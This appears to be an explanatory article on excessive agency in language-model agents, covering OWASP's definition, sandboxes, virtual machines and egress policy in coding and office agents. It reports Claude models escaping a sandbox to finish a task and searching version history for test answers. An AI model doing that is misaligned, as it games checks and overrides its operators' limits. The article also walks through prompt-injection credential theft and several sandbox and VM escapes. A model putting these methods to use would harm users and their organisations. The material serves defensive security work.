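# Excessive agency in language-model systems: how agents are contained and who owns the controls

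## What excessive agency means and how it causes harm

Excessive agency is a security weakness in software that relies on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. A system has this weakness when it holds more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, so that a mistake by the model or an instruction from an attacker turns into a damaging action. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that ranks software security risks, has included excessive agency in every edition of its list for LLM applications. Engineers respond in two broad ways. Containment limits what the system can do, whatever it tries to do. Supervision has a person or another model judge what the system does or is about to do. The two can work together, and much of the disagreement in the field is over which to rely on more.

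### How a text generator comes to act

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot act on other systems. A developer turns it into an agent by adding tools and a harness, the program that connects the model to those tools. Tools are functions or outside services, such as a database query, an email sender or a shell (the command line of a computer).

The harness sends the model the user's request, along with a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. The model may reply with text in the format of a tool call, such as the name of a mail-search function with "invoice" as the search term. The harness reads that text, runs the function with whatever credentials the developer supplied, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call, or when the harness reaches a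 step limit. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the same pattern, in which output from earlier model calls guides later ones.

The model only proposes actions. The harness, or a system beyond it, carries them out under an identity that somebody issued, and a developer can add a check there that does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

The loop also creates the best-known weakness of agents, prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Tool results return as text in the same context window (everything the model reads at a given step) as the user's instructions, so the model may follow an instruction contained in a web page or an email. Prompt injection is direct when it arrives through the user and indirect when it arrives through other content the model reads.

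Database programmers once had a similar problem, SQL injection, where text from a web form ended up running as a database command. They solved it with the parameterized query, which sends the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, that nothing equivalent exists for the context window, so every defence makes a successful injection less likely but not impossible. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM project, said in the same article that prompt injection had at first looked largely avoidable with careful programming, but that he now regards it as unavoidable.

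### The definition and its three root causes

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a model, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The cause may be a hallucination, a poorly worded but innocent prompt, a weak model, a prompt injection, a compromised tool or, where several agents cooperate, a compromised peer. Under this definition, the fault lies in the access the system already had when the malfunction occurred.

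OWASP names three root causes of excessive agency. One is excessive functionality, meaning the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that it doesn't need for its job. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a repository might install a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Or a team might try out a tool during development, switch to a better one, and leave the old one connected.

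A tool has excessive permissions when it has more access than it needs to the systems it connects to. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool meant only to read data logs in to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. In another, a tool meant to fetch one user's files connects through a privileged account that can open every user's files.

Excessive autonomy means taking a high-impact action without independent verification or approval, such as when an application deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

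A tool's functions determine what the agent can request, while its permissions determine what the receiving system will accept. A tool with a single read function and an administrator's password has the right functionality but far too much permission. The extra permission is harmless until a bug in the tool, or a function added in a later version, lets the agent use it.

The remedy for both is least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its task requires. OWASP gives the example of an agent that recommends products to customers. The agent needs to read one table of products, so its database account should allow only that. OWASP also recommends complete mediation, which means that the system receiving the requests checks every one against policy instead of relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

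### The mailbox assistant

One example in OWASP's entry combines the causes. A developer builds a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The assistant has to read messages, so the developer picks an existing mail tool that can read them but can also send them.

An attacker now emails the user a message with instructions for the model to scan the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker's address. When the user next asks for a summary, the harness fetches the new mail, including the attacker's message. The model reads the planted instructions and writes a call that searches the inbox, then another that sends what it found. The harness runs both. The assistant had the authority to make every call it made, and nobody stole a password or broke into a server.

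OWASP gives one fix for each root cause. The developer can fix excessive functionality by switching to a tool that can only read mail. The email can still trick the model into writing a call to send, but the harness has no such function to run. The fix for excessive permissions is to connect the assistant to the mail service through OAuth with a read-only scope. OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant an application a token for only stated kinds of access. The tool can then keep its send function, because the mail service will reject the request. The fix for excessive autonomy is to require the user to review every draft and press "send".

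Removing the function or narrowing the token stops the forwarding regardless of the email's contents. Manual review stops it only if the user notices something odd in the draft, and people who see many approval prompts pay less attention to each. None of these fixes stops the injection itself. After an injection, an assistant with read-only access could still omit a message from the summary or misreport its contents. If it also had a tool for opening web addresses, it could send an email's contents out as part of an address, which the read-only mail token would not prevent.

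OWASP adds that a rate limit on sending would reduce the damage. This suggestion fits an older version of the scenario better. In *LLM08*, from OWASP's first list, the malicious email makes the assistant send spam from the user's account, which an hourly cap on messages would limit quite well. In the 2025 version, the assistant forwards confidential mail, and a single message may do all the damage.

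The mail example is also easy, because anybody can say what summarising mail requires. OWASP's advice to avoid open-ended tools can be harder to apply. Under that advice, an agent that has to write a file should get a file-writing function and no shell, since a shell would also let it run any other command. But a coding agent has to run commands to do its job. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a coding agent such as its own Claude Code would have limited usefulness without the user's files, shell and network.

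Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, takes the objection further. He told ReversingLabs that software can only repair itself if the AI has enough agency to do the repairs, and that restricting this agency leaves an organisation less secure. He said, "The cure for excessive agency is more agency." The disagreement is partly about the definition, which counts only access beyond what the task needs. A repair agent needs access to the thing it repairs, so that access isn't excessive. But he is right that some tasks are too open-ended for anyone to list their needs beforehand. Least privilege then doesn't clearly determine how much access to grant, and the system's owner has to decide how much damage would be tolerable if the agent went wrong.

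### Three sources of harm, one store of access

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it holds. Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reports that training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing because agents are becoming more capable and receiving more access. The company writes that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, and that it now grants such access routinely.

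Expected loss is roughly the probability of failure multiplied by the damage. If the probability falls tenfold while the damage grows tenfold, the expected loss stays the same. An organisation that could not survive the worst case still has reason to care more about the damage than about the average loss.

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm: user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse can be malicious or careless. A careless user might ask the agent to get around an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user does not understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox (an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network its code can reach) to finish a task, and has seen them search a project's version history for the answers to a coding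 test. As models improve, it expects fewer plain errors and more unexpected routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

User mistakes, model errors and attacks can all cause harm through the same access. Suppose the mailbox assistant can still send email. A careless user tells it to deal with everything outstanding, and it writes to a client it should not have contacted. Or the model misjudges a request for a summary and replies to the sender, or an attacker's email gets it to forward the user's bank statements. A developer who removes the send function prevents all three without having to predict which would happen first. Anthropic similarly argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be taken out of it, whether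 the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

The sources also overlap in practice. Anthropic reports that in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, and the employee launched Claude Code with it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the file that holds the user's keys to Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

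That figure measures how reliably one prompt worked once a person had been deceived, not how often employees would be deceived. The attacker wrote the instruction, an innocent user submitted it, and the model did what its user appeared to want. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intent, so they had nothing unusual to detect. The company concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the key file out of reach.

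### Limits that hold and limits that usually hold

A deterministic limit always treats the same request the same way, whatever caused it. For example, a read-only database account rejects an update whether it came from a typing error, a hallucination or an attack. A probabilistic limit makes harmful actions less likely but does not rule them out. Examples include training, system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's) and classifiers (models that label inputs, outputs or proposed actions as acceptable or not). According to Anthropic, these measures influence what an agent tends to do but do not change what it can do.

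Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate rose to 5–6%. Most of this increase comes from repetition. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.001, that chance is about 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic measured a lower rate than the formula gives, but an attacker needs only one success and can try many times against an agent that reads incoming mail all day.

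Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software, told ReversingLabs that this is why he would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach. Nobody can guarantee that a model will not be fooled, but permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and they can be deterministic even though the model is not.

A deterministic rule can still be wrong. It does what its author wrote, including any mistakes, and a gap in it is open every time someone tries it. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up in its products, while a network filter it had built itself failed. Human approval combines a deterministic rule with a person's judgement. Code can guarantee that no email leaves until somebody clicks, but that person will sometimes judge wrongly.

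Controls of both kinds sit in three layers. The model layer consists of training, system prompts, classifiers and monitors, all of which are probabilistic. The platform layer consists of the harness, tool catalogue, permission checks and approval prompts. The infrastructure layer consists of isolated computing, networks, identity systems and secrets storage.

In the mailbox case, a developer who trains the model to ignore instructions inside emails is working in the model layer. Deleting the send function and adding the approval step are both changes to the platform layer. The read-only token belongs to the infrastructure layer, because the mail service's identity system enforces it. Anthropic instead sorts its own defences by whether they protect the environment, the model or the external content that the agent reads. Its environment category is closest to the infrastructure layer. Its controls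 on external content belong partly to the platform layer, where a developer can restrict a tool, and partly to the model layer, where a classifier can inspect what the tool returns.

### From eighth place to third

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, and excessive agency has risen from eighth in the first list (LLM08) to sixth in the 2025 edition (LLM06) and third in the 2026 edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), reflecting growing concern. Between the first two editions, the root causes in the entry stayed the same, but OWASP added compromised peer agents to the triggers and narrowed its recommendation for human approval from all actions to high-impact ones.

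The 2026 edition also arranges the ten risks in three rings, according to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article from a French-language security site. The outer ring contains the points of entry, which are prompt injection, supply-chain compromise and poisoned data or models. Excessive agency is in the next ring, among the weaknesses that let an attack move inwards and amplify it. The centre contains the impacts, which are leaked data, runaway consumption of resources and misinformation.

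Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 were based on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the vote carried 75% of the weight and evidence from incidents carried 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. The project leads kept the vote dominant because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The incident records could still move an entry by a tier when they differed sharply from the vote.

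Excessive agency's third-place ranking therefore mostly reflects what practitioners believe. The incident data make the ranking more credible because they agreed with the vote on this risk, though how closely is less certain. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security vendor, names excessive agency as the risk on which the vote and the data agree most clearly, yet describes sensitive information disclosure as the only one on which they agree fully.

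The ranking does not measure how often agents cause damage. That would require a count of the agents in use as well as the incidents, and public databases hold only reported incidents. The incident counts are also hard to interpret. Prompt injection, for example, would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight injection so hard that few clear cases reach a public database. This may well be true, but the count would also be low if injection were rarer than practitioners fear, or if investigators filed injection cases under the leak or deletion that followed, which is quite likely given the ring model.

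The list is also limited in scope, because it ranks the risks of a model that serves as a component inside an application. The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, say that once the model becomes an actor with tools, memory and downstream effects, the risk falls under OWASP's separate Top 10 for agentic applications. Excessive agency involves both kinds of risk. OWASP has since taken on an Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) presents as a step towards enforcing limits while agents run.

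The project leads open the 2026 list with this advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. ReversingLabs reports that they consider this approach backed by evidence for the first time, but the incident counts support it less strongly than that. The counts show which kinds of failure reach public databases, and don't compare systems that had strong limits outside the model with systems that relied on the model itself. The better argument for the advice is that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and nobody has found a way to separate them.

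## Limiting what the agent can touch: sandboxes and virtual machines

A model that can't reliably separate instructions from data will sometimes follow instructions in text it should treat only as data. Supporters of containment therefore want the decisive check made by software that never reads the text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) bases the argument on the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. In an ordinary computer those parts are deterministic, such as a processor that blocks code from running in memory marked as non-executable. If an agent's safety depends on the model's judgement, its trusted computing base includes a probabilistic part, and nobody can prove that this part will always enforce the rules. The paper describes building a provable defence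 on such a base as challenging and perhaps impossible.

Another reason to set limits in the operating system is that they cover more of what an agent does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's in-house attack team published in January 2026, points out that a harness can inspect a tool call only before running it. If the call starts a test script, the harness can't see what the script does next, and attackers often reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. The operating system handles the file and network requests of every process, so a limit there also covers the script and anything it starts.

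Supporters also expect that an agent under a hard limit can be given more freedom. Anthropic publishes a container set-up for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anybody approving each action. But an operating system enforces limits on files, processes and connections without any information about what the user wanted. An agent that can write to a project folder can still ruin the project, and Anthropic gives this warning about every isolation method it documents.

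### How much of the machine the agent shares

Isolation methods differ mostly in how much of the host computer's kernel the agent's code can still reach. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and programs use it through system calls, such as a request to open a file.

The lightest method runs the agent's commands directly on the user's system and has the kernel restrict them. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework applies a profile of permitted file and network operations to a process and everything it starts. On Linux, bubblewrap runs the command inside namespaces, which are private views of the system. The command might be able to write to the project folder but only read the rest of the disk, with no network connection. It still runs on the host's kernel under the user's account, and it can read any files the rules allow. A gap in the rules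 exposes what the user can access, and a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine.

Linux can also filter system calls with a feature called seccomp. A filter might forbid every call that opens a network connection. It can't filter by file name, because a program passes the kernel only the memory address that holds the name, so engineers pair seccomp with a separate file restriction. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described this pairing in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a kernel feature called Landlock restricted file access and seccomp blocked network calls. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists bubblewrap plus seccomp as the Linux default. With filtering, the agent still shares the host's kernel, but an attacker has fewer ways into it. A flaw in the kernel code behind any permitted call can still expose the host.

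A container also uses namespaces, usually with a seccomp filter, and gives the process its own file system. It contains none of the host's files unless someone mounts a host folder (makes it appear inside the container). All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host and the other containers. Careless configuration gives an agent an easier way to escape than a kernel flaw does. For example, Docker, a widely used container program, takes commands through a local socket (a channel between programs on one machine), and Anthropic warns that giving an agent access to this socket effectively gives it access to the host. A container also does not protect the data inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can send out anything stored there, including Codex's own credentials.

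gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is a program that answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited, filtered set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker who wants the host would generally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the host calls that gVisor uses. The price is slower system calls and the occasional program that doesn't work.

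A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, on virtual hardware supplied by a program called the hypervisor. The guest and the host share the hypervisor, the virtual devices and any mounted folders. A flaw in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of the guest, but to reach the host the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or its devices, or a mount that exposes too much. Anthropic rates a dedicated VM as the strongest separation among the options it documents, and NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel wherever possible, in either a full VM or a microVM, a stripped-down version that starts quickly. This ranking covers only kernel separation, though. A VM with the user's home folder mounted as writable protects the files in that folder less well than a strict Seatbelt profile would.

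### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described the boundaries around its products. On claude.ai, its chat site, the code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only as long as the session. Because nothing runs on the user's computer and the code cannot reach the user's folders, it can do little damage, but this also limits the work Claude can do. The boundary mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers safe from one another. Before launch, the company's reviewers concentrated on the parts built in-house, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attack.

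Claude Code works on files on a developer's own machine. At launch, it could read freely but needed approval to write, run a shell command or use the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the approval prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox, built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, that permits writes inside the project folder and denies network access by default. This cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

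Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic did not expect its users to judge whether a shell command that finds and deletes temporary files is safe. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that does not depend on their judgment, a Linux VM running on Apple's or Microsoft's own virtualization software. In the original version, Anthropic mounted the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder in the VM, and left credentials in the host's keychain. The whole agent ran inside the VM as an ordinary Linux user, and no process outside could grant it an exception.

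Anthropic's general rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. That seems right for office workers, but Anthropic's own experience makes the rule less convincing for developers, who could understand the approval prompts and still approved them less carefully over time.

### Why Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

The original Cowork ran its agent inside the VM. If the VM failed to start, the agent failed too, and the user was left with a frozen product that could not help find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and kept only code execution in the VM. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, when a local VM is down, file and web tools now keep working, while shell commands return a "workspace unavailable" error until the VM recovers.

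Anthropic also moved local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers out of the VM. These programs run on the user's machine and offer tools to an agent through MCP, a common standard for such connections. Inside the VM, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the VM changed, and some needed a database or another process on the host. Administrators now decide which servers to allow.

The VM still restricts the files and network of any code the agent runs, so the company says the move had little effect on security. But the agent's own file tools now work directly on the host, and the application checks that they stay within the connected folders. A bug in this check could give the tools access to the user's other files, with no hypervisor to block it. Moving the loop also gave up the property that Anthropic had valued in the original design, because a process outside the VM again has more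 authority than the code inside.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents, including the popular OpenClaw, and criticised all four for enforcing file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. Operating systems separate the two, so that a program compromised by malicious input can't also change the rules on which files it may open. Pirch and colleagues did not test Cowork, and they regard managed coding assistants as more tightly controlled than the agents they studied. Their criticism still applies to any design where one application both reads untrusted text and controls file access.

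By October 2026, Anthropic had changed the design again so that Cowork sessions ran on its servers by default. The agent loop and the code it runs now share a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. This puts the whole agent behind one boundary again and keeps its code off the user's computer. Existing desktop deployments can still run sessions locally. A cloud session still needs the user's files, which it requests through Anthropic's desktop app, and the app checks each request against the connected folders. According to Anthropic, a cloud session can't reach the computer while the app is closed. Any file the agent opens leaves the device for processing on Anthropic's servers.

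### Folders, links and settings files

Mounting a folder deliberately gives the agent access to files outside its sandbox or virtual machine, so designers try to limit what it can do there. Cowork offers three mount modes: read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete. The last suits documents that the agent should edit but never delete, though it could presumably still overwrite their contents. Companies can also restrict which folders their staff may mount.

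Symbolic links complicate any rule about folders. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, and a program that opens it normally gets whatever is at that location. Suppose a user connects a folder named "reports", and someone has placed inside it a link named "archive" that leads to the user's login keys. Software that checks the path as written approves "reports/archive" because it is inside the permitted folder, and the operating system then follows the link and opens the keys. Software that resolves the link first finds that the true location is outside the folder and refuses. Anthropic therefore advises developers to resolve links before they validate paths. Even then, an attacker may be able to swap the link after the check but before the file is opened, which is a reason to have the kernel enforce the rule as it opens the file.

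GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records a flaw in Claude Code that also involved links. Claude Code mishandled the working folders of Git, a version-control program. A malicious project could use symbolic links to overwrite a startup file in the user's home directory, and commands in that file then ran outside the Seatbelt sandbox.

Some files need protection even inside a folder where the agent may write. Coding agents load settings from the project, and these settings can contain hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically, or commands that start MCP servers. Hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit its own settings can add a command that later runs without restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to these files, and a user can exempt one only by turning off file isolation altogether.

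According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-25725*, Claude Code releases before 2.1.2 left one settings file unprotected on Linux if the file didn't exist when the program started. Its folder was writable, so a sandboxed command could create the file. The sandbox now puts an empty read-only placeholder at the file's path while a command runs.

### Settings that ran before the user trusted the folder

Project settings can also do harm before the agent has done anything. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. If a program acts on the project's settings before the developer answers, it may be following a stranger's instructions.

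Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three flaws of this kind that the security company Check Point reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025. In one, a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, so their startup commands ran before the user had answered the trust prompt. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), lists version 1.0.111 as the fix. In another, a setting redirected Claude Code's traffic to a server chosen by the attacker, which received the user's Anthropic API key before the user had answered the prompt.

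Accounts of the remaining flaw, which involved hooks, differ. Anthropic writes that a hook in a project's settings ran before the trust question. In Check Point's test, it ran after the researcher had clicked to proceed, with no further warning that the project's commands would execute. The difference affects which fix would work. Anthropic says that in every case it deferred reading and running the settings until after the user consented, but that would not help a user who consents without knowing about the hook. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Anthropic responded to the hook problem with a clearer warning, which leaves the decision with the user.

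It is also easy to defer only some of the commands that should wait for the user's approval. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* reports that Claude Code ran a Git command in a folder before the user had answered the approval prompt, and that a project's own Git configuration can name a program for Git to run. In version 2.0.34, Anthropic stopped that command from running before approval, but Sonar found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands too early. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

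### Did the mature software hold?

Anthropic says that standard isolation software worked while its own additions failed. Its main evidence is the network filter it wrote for Cowork, which let files leave through an approved domain. The defects in Claude Code's sandbox also fit this claim. Seatbelt and bubblewrap applied the limits they were given, and the mistakes were in Anthropic's code for setting up those limits or in commands that the code ran outside them.

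SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin, a security company, got its own code running inside a genuine Anthropic program. From there, the code could send requests to the Windows service that manages Cowork's VM. The service checked which program was calling but did not properly check the request, so Armadin could run commands in the VM as root, the account with full control, and turn off the network restrictions without needing a flaw in Microsoft's hypervisor.

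Anthropic did not accept the report as a security issue because an attacker must already be running code on the host. This is reasonable if the concern is containing the agent, since the attack goes from the host into the VM. It is less reassuring for a company worried about intruders, who could work inside the VM, where the company's security software can't inspect what they do.

SharedRoot, an attack on Macs, is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's claim. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI demonstrated it in July 2026. Cowork's local VM had write access to the Mac's file system through a mount that only the VM's root account was supposed to use. A flaw in the Linux kernel let the agent's ordinary account become root. The agent could then read and write the user's files far outside the connected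 folder, including login keys and cloud credentials, without a permission prompt.

The Linux kernel is mature software, but it failed here. The hypervisor apparently did not fail, but it could protect little because the guest already had a writable mount that gave access to the host. Anthropic had said that the original Cowork showed the guest only the selected folder and the settings folder. It had also said that only two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms work outside the guest kernel and would survive an attacker becoming root. The rule that reserved the mount for root depended on the guest kernel, so it failed when the kernel did.

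The practical risk is harder to judge. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users were exposed. SOCRadar, a security vendor, notes that the attack needed local mode, a vulnerable guest kernel and writable host files together, and that nobody has confirmed that criminals used it. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem unless users run it locally.

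These cases are consistent with a narrower version of Anthropic's claim, since nobody broke gVisor, Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a hypervisor. A handful of published flaws is thin evidence, though, because researchers tend to start with new code, and someone who can break a hypervisor may keep quiet about it. In any case, users depend on the software around the sandbox as well as the sandbox itself. The Next Web also reports that in the same month researchers escaped the sandboxes of the coding agents Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI without breaking the sandbox itself, because software around it trusted the agent too much.

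### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation takes longer to start. A local sandbox adds little delay, while a container has to be created and a VM has to boot. The bigger problem for developers is that some tools stop working. Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients can't connect from inside it, even to a permitted host, because they don't use the proxy that is the only route out. On macOS, Git can't reach a server over SSH, an encrypted login protocol that many teams use to access their code.

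Users can work around each of these failures, usually by giving up some protection. A developer can exclude a command from Claude Code's sandbox, and that command then runs with the user's full access. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a guide from the software company makandra, recommends opening every local socket on the machine, because otherwise Claude can't run the company's tests in the sandbox. The guide says makandra considers the risk acceptable. On a computer that also runs Docker, one of those sockets may effectively grant access to the host. If a strict sandbox stops people from working, their workarounds can leave it weaker than a looser sandbox they would have left alone.

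VMs also reduce what a company's security staff can see. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch processes and files for signs of intrusion. A command run in a Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox is still a process on the host, where EDR can generally observe it, but Cowork's VM appears to EDR as a single opaque process. In May 2026, Anthropic offered administrators event logs that they could retrieve afterwards, but conceded that this was not live monitoring.

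Pluto Security, a vendor, had complained that Cowork activity was missing from Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, through which customers retrieve usage records. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Compliance API now captures Cowork activity. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software still can't monitor activity inside the local virtual machine, and cloud sessions run outside the customer's computers. Anthropic tells customers who rely on EDR for compliance to consider these limits before adopting Cowork.

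### NVIDIA's controls and the defaults that ship

NVIDIA's guidance treats indirect prompt injection as the main threat to coding agents and lists three mandatory controls. The first blocks network connections except to known-good destinations, and the second blocks writes outside the active workspace. The third blocks the agent from writing to its configuration files, wherever they are, and users cannot approve exceptions. Only a person editing these files by hand should be able to change them.

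A longer list contains recommended controls:

- preventing reads outside the workspace
- sandboxing the whole development environment, including hooks and MCP servers
- giving the sandbox a kernel of its own
- asking for fresh approval each time an action would cross the boundary
- supplying secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent
- clearing out sandboxes so that code and secrets do not accumulate

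Treating limits on file reads as recommended rather than required makes sense only while the network limit holds. An agent that has read a login key can do little with it if no data can leave. If data can leave by any route, including a permitted one, how much an attacker gets depends on which files the agent can read.

The coding agents from the two largest vendors, Anthropic and OpenAI, have different defaults, according to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's as of mid-2026, including *Sandbox*.

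| | Claude Code | Codex, running locally |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| Network inside the sandbox | No domains allowed at first; a new one needs approval | Off |
| Where commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Active workspace, including temporary folders |
| Protected files in the project | Claude's settings, Git hooks and configuration, shell startup files and others | The .git, .codex and .agents folders |
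| bubblewrap missing on Linux | Commands run without a sandbox | Codex tries a bundled substitute and shows a warning |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | A Windows sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a new user relies on permission prompts until somebody turns it on. This is easy to miss in Anthropic's account of its containment work. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes another coding agent with a sandbox that users enable through a command or a setting.

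With the sandbox on, Claude Code's shell commands roughly meet NVIDIA's mandatory controls but fall short of several recommended ones. Commands can read almost the entire disk by default, and users have to name each credential file they want hidden. File tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside, and the retry runs without a prompt if an existing permission rule allows the command. Users and administrators can turn this retry off. Anthropic says the shell sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended work, and recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a VM or its separate sandbox program.

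Codex users can remove the boundary too. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles, one of which lifts all local restrictions. OpenAI's managed settings for its own staff permit only the read-only and workspace-writing modes, so employees can't choose full access.

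## Limiting where data can go: network egress policy

An egress policy defines which outbound connections a workload may make. It acts when data leaves, the last step of a theft, so it can stop the theft even if nobody noticed the instruction that started it. Limits on what an agent can read depend on these network limits. Anthropic warns that network limits also depend on disk limits, because an agent with unrestricted disk access could alter system files to gain network access.

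Outbound connections can also let an attacker in, because a program inside the sandbox can call an attacker's server and take commands over that connection. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing egress controls among four failures that the company's attack team kept finding in the agents it tested over six months. Where the egress policy was tight, the testers had to do everything by persuading the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They could often still get credentials by leading the agent to reveal them in its chat replies, which an egress policy doesn't restrict.

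### What happens to an outbound request

Suppose a coding agent tries to install a package from a public registry, an online collection of reusable code. The installer has to connect to the registry's server. Under default deny, that connection fails unless a rule permits it.

Designers often enforce default deny by making a forwarding proxy the sandbox's only route out. The proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for it. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs commands in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. Anthropic also describes a container with networking removed, which has only a local socket to a proxy on the host. With an ordinary route out, a program that ignores the proxy settings would bypass the policy. Without one, it can't connect, which is why most database clients fail in Claude Code's sandbox. Operators who need such a program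 to work can redirect its traffic to a transparent proxy, which intercepts connections even when the program ignores proxy settings.

A firewall without a proxy would have little information for deciding which connections to allow. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a paper on checking the system calls of coding agents, points out that installing a package and sending stolen data both look like a connection to a numeric address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The addresses of outside services also change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on agents running on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, therefore recommends rules based on names. Its example policy lets an agent reach the cluster's name service, a gateway to its tools and a single model endpoint.

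In Claude Code, the installer requests a connection to the registry by name, and the proxy checks that name against an allowlist. An entry that doesn't specify a port permits every port on that host. The proxy then resolves the name to a numeric address, which needs a separate check because an allowed name can lead to an internal address, such as that of the metadata service that gives cloud machines their credentials. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy has refused names that resolve only to local addresses; earlier versions connected to whatever address came back. The proxy still connects to an intranet name that resolves to a private company address if the name is on the list. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private addresses as well, unless there is a clear need for them.

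Once the proxy accepts the name and address, it relays encrypted traffic in both directions. It can read the hostname and measure how much data passes, but encryption hides which page the program requested, whether a file is coming in or going out, and whose account is in use. The hostname is weak evidence of the destination, because the program inside the sandbox supplies it. Anthropic and Docker both warn of domain fronting, in which traffic to an allowed name ends up at a site that isn't on the list.

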